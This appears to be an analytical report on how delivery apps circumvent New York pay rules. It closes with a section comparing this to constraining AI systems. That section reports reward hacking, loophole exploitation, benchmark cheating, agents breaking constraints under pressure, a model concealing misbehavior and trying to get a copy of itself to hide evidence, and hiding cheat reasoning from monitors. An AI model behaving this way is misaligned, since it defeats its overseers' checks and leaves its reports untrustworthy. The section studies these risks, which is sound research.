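These exceptions show that platforms do not always find a close substitute that defeats the rule. They are still consistent with platforms usually looking for one when the savings are large and the penalty is small or distant.

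### What economics predicts

Economists have expected such behavior for decades. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The driver lockouts are an example, because New York's utilization rate became a worse measure of drivers' idle time once it helped set their pay.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a forecast based on past behavior can fail when a policy changes, because people change their behavior in response. New York City mostly avoided this mistake because its model of the delivery market allowed for the apps' response to its pay rule. But its $3.60 deduction for couriers who wait on two apps at once still reflects couriers' habits before the rule.

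The best measurements come from rules with a threshold. Many French labor laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. There are normally fewer firms at each larger size, but the New Statesman reported that France had more firms with 49 employees than with 45, and far fewer with 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the laws' cost was equivalent to a 2.3 percent variable tax on labor. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that workers lost the most and small firms gained.

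A firm that stays at 49 employees is about as close to the threshold as it can get. The delivery apps' 54 percent utilization looks similarly close to the floor of 53 percent, but an average for a handful of companies can't show clustering the way data on thousands of firms can.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Another advantage of the French study over the platform cases is that it includes the firms that grew past 50 employees and followed the law. Nearly every platform case became known because a worker complained, a reporter investigated or a government sued. Workers, reporters and governments have no reason to act when a company updates its payroll to comply with a new rule.

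Suppose platforms face 100 rules, get around 20 and follow the other 80. If the press covers 18 of the workarounds and 4 cases of compliance, 82 percent of the 22 reported cases will be workarounds, even though platforms get around only 20 percent of the rules.

New York's laws offer likely examples of what such a reader would miss. Delivery services must now show couriers the routed distance of each trip they offer and give them itemized weekly pay statements, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. If the apps comply, hardly anyone will write about it. Advocates on each side are also selective about what they report. The Chamber of Progress's website has put the number of workers New York "locked out" at 28,000 and, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Tech Industry Group* (2026), at more than 42,000.

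The bias can also run the other way, since a workaround that software introduces gradually may never come to light.

To build a fair sample, researchers would start by listing every platform pay or status rule that governments adopted in a given period. They would split each rule into its separate requirements and record what every covered company did about each one. They would check the same levers before the rule, a year later and two years later, compare the results with unregulated cities, and decide what counts as "near" before looking at the results. For New York's pay rule, the count would include five companies that took customers' orders, Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub, HungryPanda and Fantuan. The city accused only Uber Eats and DoorDash, which handle most of the deliveries, of moving the tip prompt.

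Local Law 34 restricts permanent removals but still lets apps shut couriers out temporarily without explanation. The city's consumer commissioner, Sam Levine, told Streetsblog NYC that he would not be surprised if companies looked for new ways around the law. The most obvious way would be to stop offering shifts to couriers they would previously have removed. If the law survives in court, removals should then fall and long stretches without a shift should become more common. The city's current records would show only the fall in removals, because they leave out failed attempts to find a shift.

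## How pay rules can anticipate countermeasures

Regulators can often predict how platforms will respond to a pay rule by working out which changes would save money under its formula. Suppose a city wants couriers to earn $20 an hour, and one courier is logged in for 10 hours and spends 5.5 of them on jobs. Three formulas all give that courier $200:

- Formula A pays $20 for every logged-in hour.
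- Formula B pays only for trip time, at $20 divided by a fixed utilization rate of 55 percent, or $36.36 an hour.
- Formula C also pays only for trip time, but it divides $20 by the actual utilization rate.

The results differ once the courier's waiting time changes from the original 4.5 hours:

| Waiting time | Pay under A | Pay under B | Pay under C | Hourly pay under A and C | Hourly pay under B |
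|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $150 | $200 | $150 | $20.00 | $26.67 |
| 4.5 hours | $200 | $200 | $200 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 9 hours | $290 | $200 | $290 | $20.00 | $13.79 |

Under A and C, a platform saves $20 for every hour of waiting it eliminates, whether it schedules couriers better or locks them out. Under B, it saves nothing by cutting waiting time, so it has little reason to lock anyone out. But extra waiting costs the platform nothing under B, and idle couriers speed up deliveries, so couriers will probably wait longer.

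A platform can save money under B by shortening trips. If half an hour of trip time becomes waiting time, A and C still cost $200, while B costs $181.82. Shipt seems to have responded this way in California, where pay starts when a worker accepts an order. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) quotes Shipt's guidance that workers there can't claim orders if they are too far from the store.

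New York's standard method for couriers is a version of A, and California's guarantee for drivers is a version of B. New York's alternative method for couriers adds to B a minimum utilization rate, which limits how much unpaid waiting a company can allow. At the current $36.88 per hour of trip time, couriers at a company with 53 percent utilization average $19.55 per logged-in hour, 12 percent below the city's target of $22.13. At the 44 percent utilization of late 2023, they would average $16.23.

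### Delays in updating the utilization rate

Formula C keeps hourly pay at $20 only if the regulator updates the utilization rate immediately. New York's original formula for drivers used the previous year's records. With that delay, a platform that lets waiting double to 9 hours still pays $200 for the same trips in the first year, or $13.79 an hour. In the second year it owes $290 for those trips. If waiting has returned to 4.5 hours by then, hourly pay rises to $29.

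Over the two years, the courier averages exactly $20. But a courier who quits after the first year never gets the difference, and one who joins in the second year is paid extra for waiting that someone else did. Couriers also lose the difference if the company closes before paying it.

The two years balance only because the city measures utilization for the same length of time that it applies the result. If it measured one month and used the result for a year, a platform could lock couriers out that month to cut waiting to 2 hours, then pay $150 instead of $200 for the next twelve months. Thresholds cause a similar problem. Under New York's 53 percent test for drivers, a tiny change in utilization could lead to a large change in pay.

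### One company's waiting time or the whole industry's

A regulator using formula C also has to choose between each company's own utilization rate and an industry average. Suppose four companies each have one courier like the one above, and one company lets waiting time double. That company would pay $90 more under its own rate, but under an industry average each of the four would pay $22.50 more, so the company that caused the extra waiting would avoid three quarters of the cost.

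New York tests each delivery company's utilization every week, but for drivers it has always applied an industry-wide rate. Platforms restricted access under both approaches, so neither prevents lockouts. Using each company's own rate puts the cost on the company responsible, but it can be hard on small platforms, whose workers are probably farther from the next job on average. It would also set a lower minimum for busier companies on identical trips.

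### Tips and what the checkout screen suggests

If a courier gets $5 an hour in tips and the rule counts tips toward a $20 hourly minimum, the platform pays $15 and the courier makes $20, so the platform gains from every extra dollar in tips. If tips don't count, the courier makes $25, but the platform no longer benefits from tips and may prefer that customers spend the money on fees.

New York and Seattle both exclude tips, and some apps in each city stopped asking for them at checkout as soon as the minimum applied. Excluding tips is still safer for couriers, because even if customers stopped tipping entirely, the courier in this example would make $20, the same as if tips counted.

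A pay rule that excludes tips needs another rule for the tip screen. New York's current requirement restored about half of the lost tips. The city could go further and require companies to show customers the same tip options and defaults they show elsewhere. A company would then have to discourage tipping nationwide to discourage it in New York, which could make it harder to attract couriers in places where they depend on tips.

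Even a good tip screen doesn't stop higher fees from replacing tips. When DCWP extended minimum pay to grocery apps, it predicted that the new tipping laws would make another drop in tips unlikely, but tips on those apps fell as fees rose.

### Who may log in

When a pay formula makes drivers' waiting time expensive for a platform, the platform can turn away new applicants or lock out current workers. Turning away applicants does less harm but takes longer to work. If 2 percent of drivers leave each month, a company that stops hiring needs about five months to reduce its workforce by a tenth. A city that wants companies to limit hiring rather than lock drivers out could give them several months before the formula takes effect, or impose its own hiring freeze before there are too many drivers.

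New York already limits licenses for ride-hailing vehicles. In its 2025 notice on driver pay, the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) reports that it had decided to issue new ones only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. New drivers can still rent a car that already has a license, and the TLC says the limit expanded the market for short-term rentals. It estimates that a gasoline car costs a driver $1.03 a mile if rented and 75 cents if owned. Some of what drivers gained from weaker competition therefore probably went to the people who rent out cars.

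Guaranteed access protects existing workers but is difficult to combine with paid waiting. If 100 couriers are each paid $20 to log in for an hour and together spend 60 hours on jobs, each hour on a job costs the platform $33. If 50 more couriers use their right to log in and the number of orders stays the same, that cost rises to $50. The platform would have to raise fees, which would reduce orders. Seattle avoided this problem by leaving waiting unpaid, but its couriers' monthly earnings did not clearly rise.

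New York's 2025 driver rule lets companies limit access before a shift but generally not during one. The TLC points out that the rule's 72-hour notice requirement resembles the city's scheduling rule for retail workers. A similar rule for couriers could guarantee the shifts they have booked and require apps to give a reason for refusing them a shift. No results are available yet to show whether the driver rule has made work more predictable.

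DCWP's 2023 rule used wording that could cover couriers' lockouts, defining deactivation to include a company's decision to stop offering someone shifts or trips "on a temporary or permanent basis." DCWP removed that definition when it revised the rule to fit newer city laws. The council's newer deactivation law leaves out temporary lockouts, but Commissioner Sam Levine told Streetsblog NYC that the department is open to strengthening the law through further rules or legislation.

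### Specific bans and general clauses

A city can ban each countermeasure after it appears, or it can forbid in advance any change that a company makes mainly to avoid the rule. Tax laws often include a general ban of this kind.

Specific bans are easier for companies to follow and for officials to enforce, but they can take years to pass. A general clause would have applied to the tip-prompt change in New York from the first day, and the city would have had good evidence of the change's purpose because DoorDash publicly blamed the pay rule for it.

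DCWP could hardly have treated log-in limits as avoidance, because it wanted couriers to spend less time waiting and had told companies that they could restrict access. A company also couldn't be sure whether an ordinary fee increase violated the clause. Courts might have to decide which of several motives mattered most, and a company that didn't disclose its reasons would be in a better position than one that did.

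Worker-status laws offer an alternative because they can use a broad test that applies regardless of motive, such as the EU directive's focus on actual practice. A broad test still depends on fast enforcement. Under California's ABC test, a judge rejected Uber's defense about seven months after the law took effect, while Glovo kept its model for more than three years under Spain's presumption of employment.

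### Data that regulators and workers can check

Delivery companies in New York have to send the city monthly reports on hours, pay, fees and deliveries. Those reports did not show Uber Eats' underpayment in spring 2024. The city found that violation, and others at HungryPanda and Fantuan, by combining the reports with workers' testimony and records, according to The Polis Project's *Mamdani Holds Food Delivery Apps Accountable, and Plans More for Consumer Protection*.

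The DoorDash case proceeded similarly. Complaints from dozens of workers about missing or late pay prompted DCWP to investigate, and it then used the company's detailed pay data to find violations the workers had not reported, as the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026) explains. The data also showed how many people DoorDash had underpaid.

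DCWP's new Research and Analytics Division is leading development of software that will let DoorDash couriers send their trip and earnings data directly to the city. The division worked on the DoorDash investigation and is still hiring data scientists, according to Newsroom America's *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026). DCWP hopes to find underpayments before workers notice them. The software will be less useful for measuring lockouts unless it also records failed attempts to log in or book a shift.

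Better detection makes existing penalties more effective. Under the settlement, DoorDash will pay $3,000 to a courier it owed $1,000 and never paid. If companies always had to pay triple the withheld amount when caught, withholding pay would lose them money on average whenever the chance of getting caught was above one in three, even without fines.

The city also requires companies to keep any source code and records of software changes relevant to the rules. Uber Eats objected, but DCWP replied that auditing the results alone may not always reveal whether a company complied. Companies must also keep records of offers that workers did not accept. Those records could help show whether managers or software made a change, though DCWP would have to obtain and examine them. Local Law 123 of 2025 expands the department's subpoena powers, according to National Law Review.

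A regulator can also choose measurements that workers can check themselves. New York lets couriers set a maximum delivery distance, which the city used to measure along the app's suggested route. Couriers complained that they couldn't verify the distance because the real route often differed. DCWP switched to measuring a straight line from the first pickup, over DoorDash's objection that the change would confuse workers and take a lot of engineering.

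The new measurement lets an app combine several orders into one long, winding trip, as long as every drop-off is within the courier's chosen distance. DCWP anticipated this and requires the app to also show the route's length, so the courier can decline the trip.

### When to revise the numbers

Pay formulas become outdated even when nobody manipulates them. The TLC adjusted its mileage rate for inflation several times but did not systematically review the underlying expenses between 2019 and 2024. Its original model left out the cost of charging electric cars. By October 2024, more than 20 percent of trips were in electric or wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

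An automatic update avoids such delays but tells companies which number to influence. The TLC's switch to rulemaking for the utilization rate solves that problem but sets no deadline for a review. It might be better to require a review every two years and let the regulator choose which data to use and explain its choice.

The $3.60 deduction for couriers who wait on two apps at once is also overdue for review. DCWP said in its latest amendments that it lacked adequate data from Instacart and Shipt to change the deduction for those companies. A required review would give the department a deadline for collecting that data.

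Regulators also need to plan carefully for transition periods. DCWP required grocery apps to pay for on-call time starting July 1, 2026, but let them choose the alternative method instead, and that method's minimum utilization rate did not apply to them until about November 1. Until then, a grocery company with 40 percent utilization could pay $36.88 per hour of trip time rather than the $55.33 it would have owed under the standard method, leaving workers to bear more of the cost of waiting.

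### Prices, jobs and paperwork

Companies often object that higher minimum pay raises prices. According to DCWP, New York customers' fees had risen by $2.06 per delivery by spring 2025, less than half the increase in what the apps paid couriers. Tips are still about $1.56 below their earlier level, so if fees haven't changed since spring 2025, customers now pay roughly 50 cents more per order in fees and tips combined.

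That increase is small largely because couriers wait less. If couriers had still made 1.41 deliveries per hour, as in 2023, the hourly pay of spring 2025 would have cost the apps $14.92 per delivery instead of $8.28. A city that requires pay for waiting but forbids log-in limits should therefore expect much higher fees, fewer orders or both.

Lyft has made a similar argument about rides. It told the TLC that higher driver pay and falling demand would create a surplus of drivers and force the company to raise prices. The TLC replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing sufficient evidence for them. That reply is weak on prices, since Seattle's delivery fees rose as soon as its pay rule took effect.

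The objection that fewer people can start working is stronger against a rule like A than against B. In spring 2025, New York couriers spent about 1.03 million hours a week on trips and were logged in for 1.29 million. At 53 percent utilization and with the same trips, the apps could have admitted couriers for about 650,000 more hours a week. All the extra hours would have been waiting time, but someone who wants to try delivery work or fill a free evening might prefer that to a waitlist.

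Workers disagree about flexibility. In comments to DCWP, grocery workers both supported minimum pay and worried about losing open access to Instacart and Shipt. According to Streetsblog NYC, DCWP's October 2026 report says couriers still lack regular schedules and take risks on the road because they fear losing access. Some therefore have neither the freedom of gig work nor the security of a regular job.

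More detailed rules also take more work to administer. In 2025 DCWP told the city council that it didn't have enough money to enforce existing laws or take on new ones, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). Its budget of roughly $70 million, about 0.06 percent of the city's, also had to cover licensing more than 45,000 businesses. The new data division should help, but it also needs staff.

Instacart and Uber Eats objected that storing location data for every offer would be burdensome and could compromise privacy. DCWP dropped the requirement to keep every route and now asks for location data only when needed to check couriers' bridge and tunnel settings. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the department can still check compliance without a full record of where each courier went.

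### New York's 2027 standard

Local Law 123 requires DCWP to set minimum pay for all contracted delivery workers, including those who deliver neither restaurant meals nor groceries. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) schedules the rulemaking for October to December 2026, and the department has said the new requirements will come in 2027.

If a pay rule covers every kind of delivery, companies can't avoid it by moving work into an uncovered category. New York's first rule applied to restaurant apps but not to Instacart, even though the restaurant apps also delivered groceries. Uncovered companies could therefore compete with lower labor costs, and covered companies had a reason to move work into a category the rule left out.

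The broader standard will have to fit different jobs. DCWP's original minimum included $2.26 an hour for electric bicycle expenses, while the comparable figure for a car was $3.49. A single rate would pay drivers too little or cyclists too much. A higher rate for drivers would give apps a reason to send more orders to cyclists, which might be good for the streets but would leave drivers with less work. DCWP has started collecting trip distances, which could help it design a separate per-mile payment.

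The agenda allows for "one or more methods" of calculating pay, so DCWP could keep both of the current ones. Suppose a parcel driver works a scheduled block and spends 95 percent of it on deliveries. At current rates, the company would choose the standard method, which would cost it $22.13 per hour, compared with $35.04 under the alternative method. It might then try to save money by scheduling a three-hour block for a route that takes four. DCWP can prevent this by requiring companies to pay for the time a route actually takes.

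## What the platform cases show about constraining AI systems

New York keeps revising its pay rules because companies keep finding cheaper options that the latest version allows. AI researchers expect a similar problem when designers give an AI system a goal and then forbid the worst ways of reaching it. Their argument was theoretical at first, but experiments on trained models now partly support it.

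### The best action that remains

In Arbital's entry on the nearest unblocked strategy, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers penalize heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, so it looks for a new drug. After they ban it from giving people any drugs, it plans to pay humans to do it.

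The programmers keep changing what the system may do but never change its goal. In symbols, the system picks the action x that does the following:

maximize U(x) over all x not in B

U(x) is the score an action gets under the system's goal, and B is the set of forbidden actions. With some invented scores, the story looks like this:

| What the programmers forbid | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|
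| Nothing | Gives people heroin | 100 |
| Heroin | Gives people cocaine | 97 |
| All listed drugs | Gives people a new drug | 95 |
| Giving people any drug | Pays humans to give them heroin | 90 |
| All of these | Tells jokes | 20 |

Each of the first three bans lowers the system's score by only a few points. The last one restores the behavior the programmers wanted, but only until the system finds another option that scores above 20.

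In Yudkowsky's version, the programmers subtract 100 points for a forbidden action instead of ruling it out. That penalty would be enough here, because heroin would then score 0. But a more capable system that could score 250 with heroin would still have 150 after the penalty and would go ahead. Fines on companies have the same weakness when they are too small.

The formula doesn't require the new choice to resemble the old one. The two will be alike only if similar actions have similar scores, as the drugs do here. Moving a tip prompt fits this pattern, but threatening to leave Minneapolis doesn't.

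The problem also depends on designers being unable to state exactly what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but programmers don't need to keep adding forbidden moves to a chess program because winning is exactly defined. A city would struggle to define a decent job as exactly as it can define pay of $22.13 an hour.

Yudkowsky recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. New York's 2025 rule for drivers partly works this way. Once a driver has started a shift, the company may cut off the driver's access only for certain reasons. A complete list for a delivery app would be much harder to write. The city would have to approve every new screen and fee, including the useful ones. An AI system limited to approved actions would likewise be less useful for solving new problems.

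In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that adding penalties to a badly specified goal was hopeless, but doubted that sensible people would build advanced AI that way. They might instead build a system that chooses actions its overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky suspected that such a system would also end up searching a huge range of options for the one with the highest score. The platform cases can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which systems people will build.

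### When the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a related problem, in which a designer cares about several things but gives the system a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximize only the first two. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four values add up to no more than 100. The values in this table are invented to fit that limit:

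| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the midpoint, its own score rises another 41 percent while the total falls 29 percent. Designers who looked only at the score would see steady progress.

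The loss in this example is limited, because pushing diversity below zero would not free any more space. The paper's main theorem covers worse cases. It assumes that giving up any one thing always frees resources for another, that no extreme state is both possible and good, and that at least one value omitted from the goal can fall very far. Under these assumptions, if the system keeps maximizing the same incomplete goal, total value eventually falls below any given level, whatever optimization method the system uses.

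New York's couriers experienced a mild version of this. Their hourly pay rose under the city's minimum, while tips and open access to the apps, which the minimum didn't cover, declined. Neither collapsed, partly because the app companies were pursuing their own profits rather than trying to maximize couriers' pay, and they wanted to meet the minimum cheaply. They also needed enough couriers to deliver the food and enough customers to order it.

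*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a goal can also go wrong by rewarding a step toward what the designers want. Suppose a system earns 1,000 points each time it finishes a job, which takes 100 steps, so it averages 10 points a step. The designers then add 50 points for every step it spends at the stage just before the end. The system can now earn five times its earlier average by staying at that stage and never finishing. New York's utilization rate had a similar flaw. Busier drivers were supposed to earn more over a working day, but Uber and Lyft could raise the rate by shortening the day.

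Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. The first, requiring the system to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, prevents the harm but can also prevent any benefit. In the website example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 makes it impossible to raise the combined score for revenue and engagement. It is also hard to tell a system to protect things nobody has thought to list.

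The second remedy is to update the goal often, each time choosing the values where extra resources would do the most good. At the start, raising revenue from 1 to 2 would use 3 of the 100 units, while raising diversity from 7 to 8 would use 15. The designers would therefore begin with revenue and engagement, then stop the system once all four values reached 5. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, even from other starting points.

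Regular updates work only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly compared with how often people can respond, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Platform regulation often doesn't meet the other two conditions. Apps in New York moved the tip prompt much faster than the city could bring it back, and companies often sue or campaign against new rules.

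### Contracts that nobody can complete

Economists have studied incomplete instructions for decades, because employers can't write a contract that covers everything an employee might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty for similar reasons. They can't think of every situation, covering more of them takes time and money, and some things they care about are too hard to measure or describe. They may also leave gaps on purpose, to fill when they know more.

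Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its goal doesn't cover vases. A person with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase, knowing that courts, employers and colleagues will treat the contract as if it included a duty not to break things. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside rules and norms, since nobody can program all of them in advance.

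The people who run delivery apps understand such norms well, but they still moved the tip prompt. Someone who read the ban on counting tips toward minimum pay for its purpose, as the box carrier reads a contract, might have concluded that the apps shouldn't discourage tips either. The managers read the ban literally and faced no consequences for two years. The cases suggest that understanding a rule's purpose is of little use if nobody enforces it, which is consistent with the paper's view that norms need penalties behind them.

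The two authors also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. They cite economists who argue that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than rewarding them for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from skills the tests don't measure. The TLC made a similar choice when it stopped adjusting drivers' pay automatically to the measured utilization rate.

### How trained models respond to gaps in rules

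Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that score well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an early example in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to go around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) comes closer to what the platforms did. The researchers gave language models a goal that conflicted with the user's, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, and then presented an ambiguous request from the user. If the user asks for "some" of the rings, handing over one satisfies the words but probably not the user. Models chose readings that favored their assigned goal. Because the researchers supplied that goal, the experiment shows that models can exploit loopholes but not how often they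 would do so in ordinary use.

The testing organization METR (2026) found how much such behavior can distort a measurement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Its results depended on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
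| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the lowest has an error range of 5 to 40 hours. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, although the task wording may have affected this result.

METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test and using methods that the task forbids. For a platform, exploiting a bug would usually be an adaptation to the rules, and using a forbidden method would be a violation of them. Only the bug exploits are good evidence that AI systems turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, and METR doesn't report how much of the cheating was of each kind.

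In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in artificial data-analysis tasks and tested seven advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They classed 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had already identified as invalid, so a clearer explanation of the rule would not have been enough. The researchers call their result a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when available. That seems too strong, because planted shortcuts may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

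Training can make the behavior more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks. One had gone through additional reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, the rate of exploits was 0.6 percent for the original model and 13.9 percent for the one with additional training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of a link between the training and the exploits, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" seems right, since the comparison covers only one family of models.

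Constraints sometimes hold under pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Some versions of the instructions demanded a particular result, while others only created pressure to reach it. Violation rates ranged from 0 percent, for at least one model, to 62.8 percent, and most models broke the constraints in at least a quarter of cases. Like some platform managers, other models seemed to recognize that they had acted wrongly, since they later rated their own actions as unethical.

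None of these percentages measures what a model does after its developers close one loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report this, which would be the most direct test of Yudkowsky's argument. A useful experiment would be to close loopholes one at a time, record the model's next action, and count how often it does the task properly instead of finding another loophole. Grubhub's decision to keep its tip prompt would count as doing the task properly.

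### Where platforms and AI systems differ

The platform cases most closely resemble the problem of constraining AI systems in that a rule can restrict behavior without changing the goal behind it. New York's rules on pay and tipping left the companies' interest in profit unchanged, and an AI system with a fixed goal could similarly respond to a series of bans by pursuing that goal in other ways.

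Arbital itself warns that people obeying the law are "poor analogies for mathematical algorithms." The platform cases are a biased sample, and they mainly show how managers respond to rules. They can show that even a regulator with years of experience leaves gaps in its rules, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI system is to find those gaps.

Governments can also pressure managers personally, as Spain did with Glovo's chief executive. An AI system can't be fined or imprisoned. A government can fine the company that develops or uses it, but the company then has to find a technical way to change what the system does.

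Platforms make large changes slowly and mostly in public, but an AI agent can try many approaches within one task, and outsiders may never see them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior. In incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behavior, because the detection suggested the company would also catch more serious problems. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

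Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the same concern applies if developers try to stop cheating by penalizing any reasoning that mentions it. A model might stop mentioning cheating but continue to cheat, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning. A general ban on avoiding a pay rule could likewise teach companies to hide their reasons.

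Platforms can openly fight the rules, as Uber did with Proposition 22. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system strongly strategic if it could manipulate people, rewrite its own goal or resist being switched off, and weakly strategic if it only pursues a goal that differs from what people want. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is of weakly strategic behavior, though attempts to hide evidence go somewhat further. In their ability to fight the rules, platforms are therefore a better model of a future AI system than of most current ones.

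The most hopeful difference is that developers can change what a model tends to do. New York can't make DoorDash care less about profit, but an AI company can reward a model for following the purpose of its instructions. If that worked well, developers would need fewer specific bans. But they have to reward something they can measure, and that measure may be incomplete too. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that more training can make exploits more common, depending on what the training rewards.

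### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence gradually as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and government. Most warnings about losing control of AI instead involve a sudden takeover. In Jedlička's summary of the gradual process (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people eventually can't reverse the change.

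The platform cases could support this argument in two ways. First, Uber and DoorDash did not need rogue software to get around a pay rule. A system that did exactly what its owner wanted could have helped a company lock out drivers or discourage tips, so making AI obedient to its owners wouldn't protect everyone else. Second, a series of lawful changes can reduce what people gain from a rule without any single event that everyone recognizes as a crisis.

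Workers' ability to resist also depends partly on companies needing them. Courier protests in Barcelona won a concession from Glovo, but there would have been no couriers to protest if robots had made the deliveries. Governments could likewise face less pressure if they no longer depended on their citizens' work and taxes. The platform cases provide the least evidence on this point, because all of these companies still depended on human drivers and couriers.

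Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organize, and change the rules, so a society is unlikely to slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. The platform cases give this objection considerable support. Drivers helped reporters document lockouts, couriers protested, and regulators and prosecutors pursued the companies. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future will be safe, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

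An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and that trustworthy AI could help them respond. New York's regulators learned from the first lockouts, and better software may help them find underpayments. But learning took years, and the response was sometimes weaker than the original rule, as in Minnesota. People can correct a gradual loss of influence only if they act while they still have the means to oppose it. Spain was able to spend years changing Glovo's model because Glovo never gained the power to stop the inspectors.
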